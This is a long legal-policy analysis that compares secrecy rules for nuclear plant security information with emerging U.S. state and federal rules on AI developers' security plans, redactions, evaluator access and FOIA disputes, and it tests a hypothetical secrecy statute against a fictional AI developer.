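In September 2003 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC's chairman to criticise a mock attack exercise at the plant. According to POGO (2005), the NRC claimed that the letter contained SGI and threatened the group with civil and criminal sanctions if it kept distributing the letter. POGO hired lawyers and threatened to sue. The two sides then settled, so the NRC never had to defend its threat in court.

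The same year, a magazine published an article by freelance writer Rene Chun that quoted a former member of the plant's security department by name. NRC staff decided that at least one quotation contained SGI. The former employee said Chun had misquoted him, while Chun said he had recordings. In July 2004, the NRC demanded the tapes and Chun's testimony. In the NRC's *In the Matter of Rene Chun* (2004), the commissioners held that he had to testify about the interviews. They reasoned that he had little confidentiality left to protect because he had already named and quoted his source. The magazine said it had accidentally thrown the tapes away.

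The commissioners noted that Chun was not the target of the investigation, even though he had published the information. They may have doubted that they had authority over a writer, or preferred to pursue the person who had broken a duty of trust.

A subpoena can still discourage reporting much as a penalty would, since sources may stop talking to reporters who might have to testify. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed several *New York Times* reporters over their coverage of safety concerns about the president's new aircraft, then withdrew the subpoenas 13 days later, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times national security reporter subpoenaed by DOJ* (2026). *Subpoenas of New York Times Reporters* (Vile, 2026) pointed out that no federal shield law limits such demands.

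### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government did win an injunction against a publisher under another part of the Atomic Energy Act. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear secrecy, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data, the Act's category for information about nuclear weapons and their materials, and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

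James Goodale (1979), who had been the *Times*' lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case, explained the government's theory in a newspaper column, *'Born Classified'*. Under that theory, the government had to show only that the information met the Act's definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from an official source.

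The judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in building one. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no specific statute banned their publication. He also saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

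Warren relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. This argument is serious, but it gives little weight to the likelihood of disaster, so it could justify stopping almost any article that officials connect to a large enough catastrophe. Warren found at one point that publication would cause immediate harm, but his finding elsewhere that it "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed to build a bomb falls well short of Stewart's test.

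#### The public sources

The magazine argued that other people could find the same information. Warren replied that only five countries had built a hydrogen bomb in the 26 years since the first American one. But he had just said that building one took a large industry and many skilled scientists, so the small number of countries with the bomb was weak evidence that the ideas were secret.

By June the magazine could also point to two government reports that officials had declassified by mistake and that had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. The government agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts it called the essential secret of the bomb. Warren kept the injunction anyway. He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the "public domain", and he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had seen them. He dismissed newspaper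 and magazine articles on the subject as speculation. According to the magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the court record included more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the concepts.

The case ended because another publication, the Madison newspaper *The Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb's design on 16 September. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, had sent the letter to a senator. The government moved to drop its case on 17 September. It said it might bring criminal charges, but it never did. *The Progressive* ran the article unaltered in November, six months late, according to Morland.

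#### Its weight as a precedent

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc*, wrote that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. Judges can cite the opinion but don't have to follow it, because it came from a trial court at a preliminary stage and no higher court reviewed its reasoning. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed.

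A court might also hesitate to extend the *Progressive* ruling to a power plant. Warren compared the article to publishing troop movements in wartime and described the hydrogen bomb as the most destructive weapon in history. A leaked guard schedule is less dangerous, though it could contribute to a terrible attack, and the plant can write a new one. The NRC would at least have a statute to rely on, because the section that authorised the injunction against *The Progressive* covers violations of any regulation issued under the Act, including the SGI rules.

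### Facts an outsider works out

Suppose a retired engineer watches the invented plant from a public road for three weeks. She times the patrols, compares a recent photograph with an old building plan, and correctly estimates that the guards need 105 seconds to reach the pump rooms. Nobody leaked anything to her, but she may have "produced" SGI, like the hearing expert who tests the alarm in her own laboratory. Read literally, the NRC's rule could apply to her estimate as soon as she wrote it down, much as the government said the Act applied to Morland's article.

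The government's best argument is that she has created something new, because without her article an attacker would have needed three weeks and some engineering knowledge to reach the same answer. Warren accepted a version of this argument. He noted that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the force of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which showed that a skilled person can find secrets in public material that most readers would miss.

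The example also supports the engineer's case. If Taylor could work out the answer from a magazine, so could a capable foreign physicist, and anyone planning to attack the plant could see what she saw from the same road. Silencing her would keep the weakness from the neighbours more reliably than from an attacker. She made no promise, received nothing from the government and used no stolen document, so her claim is stronger than that of any speaker in the previous examples.

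The age of her material would matter too. The NRC (2006) acknowledged that some sensitive information about nuclear plants was still publicly available, but said the amount was limited and the information was of minimal use because of its age and later security improvements. The agency would find it hard to justify an injunction against someone for reprinting that information. It would have a better case if she had found a cheap way to defeat a lock that dozens of plants used. A court might then consider ordering a short delay in publication while the plants replaced the lock, though even that would be a prior restraint.

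### Refusing to release records

The government can refuse a reporter's request for information much more easily than it can stop a reporter from publishing information already in hand. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a sheriff refused to let a San Francisco broadcaster film the part of a county jail where a prisoner had killed himself, and the Supreme Court sided with the sheriff. There was no majority opinion, but four of the seven justices who took part agreed that the First Amendment gives neither the public nor the press a general right to information the government controls.

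In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Court unanimously let Virginia limit its public records law to its own citizens. The challengers relied on other parts of the Constitution, but the Court repeated that there is no constitutional right to all the information that freedom of information laws provide. A reporter's right to a nuclear security record therefore comes almost entirely from statutes, and Congress can narrow it.

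Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding the records or set particular criteria for withholding them. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 expressly. If the statute qualifies, a judge decides whether it covers the requested record. Suppose a reporter requests a nuclear plant's security plan and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. She can dispute whether a given page meets the section's terms, but if it does, she can't win by showing that the public would benefit from reading it.

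An agency can lose a records case if it has no suitable statute to rely on. Glen Milner, who lived near a Navy base in Washington state, asked for maps showing how far damage from an explosion in the base's weapons stores could reach. The Navy relied on Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". For 30 years, lower courts had interpreted those words broadly to include records that might help someone break the law. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the exemption covers only matters such as hiring, pay and parking. It recognised the Navy's security concern, but said the government could classify such records if they qualified, or ask Congress for a new exemption.

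That ruling weakened labels such as "Official Use Only", since stamping a page does not exempt it from disclosure. The ruling did not affect section 147.

Withholding a record differs from punishing publication largely because the reporter can still investigate and publish. If the NRC wrongly refuses her request, she can interview guards, watch the road and print whatever she learns, whereas a wrongful fine for an article may lead her and other reporters to avoid the subject. Judges therefore ask the NRC to show that a statute allows it to withhold a record, but to justify a penalty under the Constitution. The agency also has more practical control over a record it holds than over a copy on a newspaper's website.

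### Closed hearings

In the Catawba dispute over plutonium fuel, the NRC showed the opponents' expert some protected documents, but it refused similar access in a later case about Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, had won a 2006 ruling that the NRC must consider terrorism in its environmental review of a spent fuel storage site at the plant. NRC staff then concluded that even the worst plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to well under 5 rem of radiation, but they kept the attack scenarios secret.

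The group suspected that the staff had ignored the possibility of an attack that would set the fuel on fire. It asked for a closed hearing in which its lawyer and expert could see the data, and the NRC refused. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2011), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the refusal. Neither the environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act required such a hearing, so the NRC could decide that the risk of holding one outweighed the benefit, even if the group's representatives had security clearances. The NRC still had to consider any evidence the group submitted.

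The ruling interpreted statutes and did not decide a First Amendment claim. The group also never challenged the NRC's use of FOIA exemptions, including its reliance on a broad reading of Exemption 2 that the Supreme Court rejected three weeks later. Still, the group had to argue against an analysis it could not read and accept the staff's assurance that the fire would not change the outcome.

Courts can also find that an agency withheld too much and still leave the agency's decision in place. The law firm Perkins Coie described a 2017 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that the Navy had disclosed too little about a planned missile wharf. The court called the violation harmless because disclosing more would not have improved public participation or changed the decision.

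The First Amendment gives the public, including reporters, a right to attend criminal trials, but appeals courts disagree about whether a similar right covers government agency hearings. After the September 2001 attacks, the chief immigration judge closed every deportation hearing that the government linked to its terrorism investigation. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit held that the public had a right to attend and that officials had to justify closing each hearing. Weeks later, the Third Circuit ruled the opposite way in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, because such hearings had not always been open and even minor details might help terrorists. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Third Circuit case. In 2012, the Second Circuit recognised a right to attend hearings about rule-breaking on New York's public transport.

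Even the Sixth Circuit would let officials close a hearing if they gave specific reasons and closed no more than necessary. The NRC could probably exclude reporters while witnesses discussed guard positions, but the court might strike down a rule closing every hearing on plant security. None of these cases would have helped Mothers for Peace, which wanted to be admitted to a closed hearing rather than have it opened to the public.

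### Secret rules and fair notice

On 4 July 2002 John Gilmore tried to fly from California to Washington without showing identification. Airline staff said the government required it, but the government would not show him the rule, which it treated as sensitive security information. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit read the rule in private and ruled against him. The court found that he had fair notice even though he could not read the rule, because signs and airline staff had told him to show identification or go through a more thorough search. It also noted that the policy carried no criminal penalty.

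FOIA includes a similar principle. Agencies must publish their general rules, and they can't use an unpublished rule against a person who lacks "actual and timely notice" of its terms. A nuclear plant's owner would find it hard to complain that details of the design basis threat are secret, because the NRC gives them to the owner. Fair notice does little for the plant's neighbours, who can't read those details but don't have to defend the plant. Their complaint is that they can't judge whether the standard is strong enough.

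They may also have no say when the NRC writes such standards. In an order published in the Federal Register (2004), the NRC let certain companies comment on draft documents about radioactive materials but refused to release the drafts to the public.

Fair notice is a greater problem for outsiders who might face a penalty. The SGI rule is public, but a writer may not be able to tell which of her sentences break it. In the Indian Point dispute, the NRC at first said it had no obligation to identify the passages in POGO's letter that it considered SGI. POGO could not know which criticisms would put it at risk of prosecution, so its only safe option was to withdraw the whole letter.

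The NRC had one understandable reason for refusing to point to specific sentences, since doing so confirms that they are accurate. But it could point to them privately, as it eventually did, and POGO then sent a new version that still criticised the exercise in detail. POGO also reported that the NRC dropped some of its claims once senior officials became involved. In its 2005 comments on the SGI rules, POGO asked for an administrative appeal, because anyone who disagreed with an SGI decision otherwise had to go straight to court.

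## How AI law treats security plans now

The owner of a nuclear plant writes its security plan for the NRC and must keep it from anyone without a need to know. State laws on advanced AI instead require a developer to publish an account of how it manages catastrophic risks on its website, though the developer may redact the parts that would be dangerous to reveal.

### What California makes companies publish

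The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and how it responds to serious incidents. Another is how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders.

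This part of a framework can be much less detailed than a security plan, because the company only has to describe how it "approaches" the subject. In the earlier example, 14 engineers can copy the weights, and each needs a physical key and a colleague's approval. The developer could write in its framework that only a few employees can copy the weights and that every copy needs a second person's approval. That would probably satisfy SB 53 without revealing the number of engineers or the type of key. The company does not need the state's approval for its framework.

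The company must follow its own framework. If the framework bars engineers from copying the weights by themselves and the company lets one do so, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A nuclear plant's owner must also follow its own plan, but NRC inspectors can visit the plant and count the guards. SB 53 gives no one the power to inspect, so the attorney general would probably learn of a violation from an employee's report or a failure that outsiders noticed.

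The company can also change its promises. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not have to show that the new version is as protective as the old one. By contrast, a nuclear plant's owner needs the NRC's approval for any change that makes its security plan less effective.

### Redactions

SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full text for five years.

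If the framework did mention the 14 engineers, the company could replace the number with a note saying it had removed staffing details that might help a thief choose whom to bribe. Readers would then know something was missing and could judge whether the reason sounded plausible.

The AI developer decides what to remove from its own document, using five broad grounds. For SGI, the NRC lists the types of information that count and must find that disclosure could cause significant harm. The trade-secret ground also goes beyond security, because it lets a developer remove a passage just to keep it from competitors. A nuclear plant's owner can't mark a page as SGI for that reason.

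SB 53 does not require companies to send the state the text they redacted. The attorney general could presumably obtain that text in an investigation and check whether the redaction was necessary, which may be why companies have to keep it. SB 53 also gives companies some reason to be honest about what they redacted, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

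SB 53 does not forbid anyone to repeat the redacted text. If an engineer gave the unredacted document to a reporter, the company might sue the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but SB 53 would not penalize the engineer or the reporter. SB 53 also bars companies from silencing or punishing certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Like the law for nuclear guards, it does not expressly protect reports to the press.

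### Confidential filings

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but this duty of secrecy doesn't bind the company or the public.

SB 53 exempts these summaries from California's public records law, along with reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers. The state constitution required the legislature to justify the exemption. The legislature found that the documents "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. That is a weaker standard than the finding of harm required for SGI.

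From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents without naming the companies. That report could leave out a theft of model weights, because such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights and spent a year studying them, SB 53 would probably not require the company to report the theft during that year, even though its security measures were meant to prevent such thefts.

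SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore use a contract to stop a developer from publishing information that California would otherwise require.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and a major amendment in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

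The original bill, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, let developers make "appropriate redactions" to their protocols, including those necessary to protect public safety. The amendment replaced that text with a new article. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, much of the new article came from California's law, though lawmakers kept several of their own provisions. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeats California's stated intent "to create more transparency".

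The amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer could presumably write one framework to satisfy both states.

Illinois passed a broadly similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Unlike California's law, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) described this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could compare a company's published promises with what it does, and would presumably need to see at least some details that the public can't.

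### Redactions by contract

Some developers have also given outside evaluators access by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

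In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The First Amendment does not limit these private agreements, which bind only the evaluators who accepted them. In return, the evaluators can enter the companies and study their systems, which they otherwise had no right to do.

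The drawback is that a company can edit an evaluator's report on its own security. Suppose the evaluator finds that 3 of the company's 14 engineers can copy the model's weights without a colleague's approval. The company would have a good reason to remove the explanation of how they could do it until it had fixed the problem, but a much weaker reason to remove the finding that its controls had failed. SB 53's duty to explain redactions probably would not cover the evaluator's report, because it applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law.

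### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government has kept its own rules for testing AI models secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine powerful models before their release, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Developers would give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

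A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the framework and open-source developers were largely left out. If so, large companies can prepare for the tests while smaller rivals have to guess what they involve.

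Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The public can't read even the general rules of the AI framework, whereas the NRC publishes its nuclear security regulations.

#### Whether it is voluntary

The executive order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, but Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers had little real choice. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It got the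 administration's approval for a broad launch in July.

Both events came before the framework was final, so they don't show what its terms require, but they suggest why a developer might hesitate to refuse. Conner, who works for the Center, a progressive policy group, also warned of a hypothetical case in which an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a model and denies it to the other. He accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wanted Congress to write the rules and provide for disclosure and court review.

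Just Security pointed out that the order did not rely on any statute that would allow compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a company that wants the government's goodwill may prefer to cooperate. If officials tried to enforce the framework's terms against a developer that had never seen them, the developer could also object that it lacked fair notice.

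#### The suit for the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. On 1 September it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked the court to order the agencies to release all non-exempt records by the end of September, with a list justifying anything they withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

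The government produced 132 pages by mid-September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it had found 30 relevant records and would not release any part of them. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

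Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the government's list as follows.

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's case seems strongest on the messages. It said it had compiled the names from confidential customer lists, and Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. There is also a security argument, because a thief who wanted an unreleased model could use the names to choose which partners to break into.

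The case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security records, and the government said disclosure could cause "grave damage". That may be true of particular tests, but it is harder to believe of every sentence in a document that officials discussed with industry. The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, whereas the framework is the government's own policy.

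Exemption 5 protects presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberations. Once officials adopt a document as policy, it is usually harder for them to withhold it as a deliberation, though they might still be able to withhold it as a presidential communication.

No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December, and the framework was evidently still unpublished.

### RAND's proposal for submitted plans

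California's frameworks are public but contain little detail, and nobody outside the government and the companies it consulted can tell how much detail the federal framework demands. Mitch and colleagues described a system in which a regulator would receive and check a detailed security plan. They said they based it on seven compliance regimes but listed eight, including those of the NRC and CFATS. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few of them worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

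The strictest of their models would need a new act of Congress. It would turn the Commerce Department's existing AI centre into a regulator and sort developers into three tiers by how much computing power they used in training. The top tier would start at 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses.

Developers in the top two tiers would assess their weaknesses, then submit a plan explaining how they would meet the security standards. The regulator would review the plan and inspect the company to check that it matches the plan. Government hackers could test some developers' defences. If a company failed to fix a problem, the regulator could fine it or suspend its work on a model. For the worst violations, fines might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2 per cent of annual revenue.

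The top tier would have to protect its weights against sophisticated foreign governments, which is more than the NRC requires of a reactor's owner. The higher standard makes sense for AI because a foreign intelligence service could copy weights over a network without sending anyone to the site, but it would be much harder to meet.

Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produced the best security, but found evidence that companies' own assurances are not enough. The Defense Department once let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found some that had not even set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. California's reliance on companies to follow their own frameworks could have the same weakness.

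The regulatory model includes few rules for protecting what companies submit. Developers would register their AI models through a secure portal, and the regulator's annual report on security would not name them. But Mitch and colleagues did not specify who could read a plan, whether FOIA would apply to it, or what would happen to someone who leaked it. Without a specific FOIA exemption, the regulator would have to classify the plans or rely on a general exemption, such as the one for confidential business information, to keep them secret.

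Under the model, the regulator could publicly name a company that broke the rules, describe the violation and report whether the company had fixed it. This would put pressure on the company, but a notice that it still had weak controls on copying its weights would also show thieves where to look. The NRC withholds details of its more serious security findings for this reason. An AI regulator could publish the company's name and the fine at once, and describe the weakness after the company had fixed it.

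## Testing a secrecy rule for AI security plans

No federal law makes AI developers file secret security plans, and no court appears to have ruled on a duty to keep such a plan secret. The five clauses below adapt the nuclear and chemical rules into a short AI statute so that we can ask how each part would fare in court. They were written for this report as an illustration and do not come from any bill.

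1. The developer of a covered AI model must write a security plan, file it with the Agency and carry it out.
2. The Agency's copy is exempt from disclosure under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act.
3. An employee, contractor, auditor or official who receives the plan for an authorised task may not disclose its contents to anyone without a need to know.
4. The developer may not disclose the contents of its own plan to anyone without a need to know.
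5. Nobody else who acquires the contents of a plan, by any means, may disclose them.

The Agency could fine anyone who broke the last three clauses, and could ask a judge to block a disclosure in advance.

Suppose the law covers a fictional developer called Tamarack. Under its plan, 14 engineers can copy the model weights, and each needs a physical key and a colleague's approval to do so. One engineer finds an old maintenance account that lets three of the 14 copy the weights on their own. She tells her managers, who do nothing for two months, and then she talks to a reporter.

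| Clause | Likely test | Closest precedent | How secure it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write and file | A rational reason, or a stricter test in the Ninth Circuit | *Full Value*, with *NetChoice* against | Strong for facts, weak for opinions about speech |
| 2. Records exemption | No First Amendment test | *Houchins* and *McBurney* | Very strong |
| 3. Insiders | Reasonableness or intermediate scrutiny | *Snepp* and *Seattle Times* | Fairly strong for details learned through access |
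| 4. The developer | Strict scrutiny | *Twitter*, with *Butterworth* against | Doubtful as written |
| 5. Everyone else | An interest "of the highest order", or the heavier burden for a prior restraint | *Bartnicki* and the Pentagon Papers case | Very weak against the press |

### Writing and filing the plan

A Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws helps show how Congress should word the first clause. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The judges treated these reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

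The judges applied strict scrutiny to two other requirements and found that both probably violated the First Amendment. One covered emissions by suppliers and other third parties, which a company would often have to estimate. The other required reports on climate-related financial risk, for which companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The ruling is preliminary, so California can still try to prove its case.

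Asking Tamarack how many engineers can copy its weights is like asking a company about its own emissions, since Tamarack can count the engineers. Asking it to vouch for the security of the firm that rents it computers would be more like the question about suppliers. The Agency could avoid that problem by making the firm file its own plan. Asking how likely an employee is to steal the weights is riskier than it was before November, though employee theft is much less politically contested than climate policy.

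Tamarack could also cite the judges' point that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. By the same reasoning, it could argue, Congress should simply require two-person approval and send inspectors. The Agency would reply that developers' systems differ and change too often for one fixed rule, and it could add that *Full Value* required only a rational reason for a factual filing with a regulator. That reply is probably good enough if the form follows Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to legislators, which is to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

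Confidential filing also weakens a company's claim that the rule takes its property. Lawfare reported that xAI, in its suit over training-data summaries, argued that forced publication took its trade secrets without compensation. Tamarack would find that harder to argue if only the Agency and its auditors read the plan.

### Exempting the filed copy

The reporter has no constitutional right to the Agency's copy, so she would have to show that the exemption does not cover the record she wants. Congress would have to cite Exemption 3 by name, as the draft does.

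The policy objection to this clause is that officials could read "the Agency's copy" to include everything they write about the plan. The reporter would then be unable to learn how many plans the Agency has approved or how many inspections it has missed. DHS kept that kind of failure from the public for years in the chemical programme. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exemption to the plan itself and requiring the Agency to publish both totals.

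*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government can assure them it will keep the information secure. After the 2024 intrusion into CISA's chemical database, developers would have reason to doubt that assurance. The Agency could keep a short version of each plan and have inspectors read the most sensitive pages at the company.

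### Silencing insiders

An auditor or an Agency official would have a weak claim to a right to reveal how the maintenance account works, because they would know about it only through privileged access. The engineer also accepted a position of trust, and a court would probably let the Agency stop her from explaining how to use the account while it is still open.

But she is a private employee, and much of the plan is ordinary knowledge in her profession. If she used two-person approval at her last job, she can reasonably object to a law that stops her from discussing it at a conference once Tamarack has put it in a plan. It is harder to say whether the rule covers her complaint about her managers. The plan does not mention the two months of inaction, but the Agency could argue that her complaint reveals that one of the plan's controls does not work.

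Putting the ban in a statute could also weaken whistleblower protection. Robert MacLean, the air marshal, kept his protection because only a regulation banned his disclosure, whereas the third clause would be a statute. An Agency official who told the reporter that inspectors had ignored the account could lose that protection unless Congress wrote an exception.

### Silencing the developer

Tamarack might want to publish part of its plan to reassure customers, or to show that the Agency had made it buy a security system that doesn't work. The fourth clause would forbid both. It might also forbid Tamarack from saying publicly that every copy of the weights needs a second person's approval, although California now expects developers to publish statements like that.

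The government would rely on the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), but Twitter had received the restricted information from the government. Tamarack would be giving the government information about controls it had built itself. It knew about them before anyone asked, much like the grand jury witness in *Butterworth*, who already knew the information he gave in his testimony.

A court might also wonder what the clause would achieve. Tamarack already has strong reasons to hide the maintenance account, since a thief could use it to steal the company's most valuable property. The clause might therefore mostly stop general descriptions and criticism of the Agency. The government could answer that companies make mistakes, and that a thief could use the weights to harm people who had no say in what Tamarack published.

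Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the U.S. government can order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention, even one developed entirely with private money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists 6,471 such orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Most cover work done with government support, but 49 of the orders in fiscal year 2016 applied to private inventors who had no such support. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) thought these looked like prior restraints and were arguably unconstitutional, but found that few people had challenged the Act in court.

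That practice only weakly supports the fourth clause. The lack of challenges has given judges little chance to decide whether the orders are valid. Each order also applies to a particular patent application, and some only restrict exports, whereas the clause would cover every page of every plan.

Congress might do better to have developers agree to secrecy in exchange for a benefit. In one of the voluntary models that Mitch and colleagues describe, only developers that want to sell AI to the federal government would have to submit security plans. If Tamarack accepted a narrow secrecy term to win a federal contract, the government could compare that term to the secrecy agreement in Snepp. The First Amendment also limits the conditions in government contracts, so a term that stopped Tamarack from criticising the Agency would still be invalid.

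### Silencing everyone else

The reporter made no promise to Tamarack or the Agency. Suppose she wants to publish three things: that the managers ignored a warning for two months, that three of the 14 engineers can each copy the weights without help, and what the account is called and how it can be used. The fifth clause treats all three the same way.

A court would almost certainly protect the report about the managers and probably the one about the three engineers. The government has a real argument for blocking publication of the account's name and the instructions, because readers don't need them to judge Tamarack and a thief could use them that night. But Tamarack could close the account in minutes. A judge would ask why Tamarack hadn't done so before the government came to court, and it would be very hard to justify blocking publication after the account was closed.

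The closest scholarship is about secrecy for AI research, not for security plans. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined a scheme for the government to classify dangerous AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research. They support the idea but concluded that using it to block publication would be a "classic prior restraint", subject to the test from the Pentagon Papers case. They found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

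Mark and Scher also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The evidence of danger has grown since then. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called its cyber capabilities unprecedented. Better evidence that a model is dangerous would help the government show that preventing its theft is a compelling interest, but the government would still have to link a particular article to a likely theft.

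The words "by any means" also cover an outside researcher who finds the maintenance account herself while testing Tamarack's public systems. The law would discourage her from telling other companies that might have the same flaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* instead recommends that researchers and companies coordinate the disclosure of flaws so that the companies can fix them.

### How far the nuclear comparison helps

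Reactor owners accept detailed security duties when they apply for their federal licences. AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model. The federal review of new models is formally voluntary, though HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A company that cooperates under that threat has not clearly agreed to stay silent, so the government would find it harder to argue that Tamarack accepted the fourth clause as a condition of doing business.

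Chemical companies are more like AI developers in this respect, since they did not need a federal security licence either. CFATS covered them because of the chemicals they stored, much as an AI law might cover a developer because of the model it trained. But CFATS gives the Agency little legal support, because no court appears to have decided whether its secrecy rule could stop a company from discussing its own plan.

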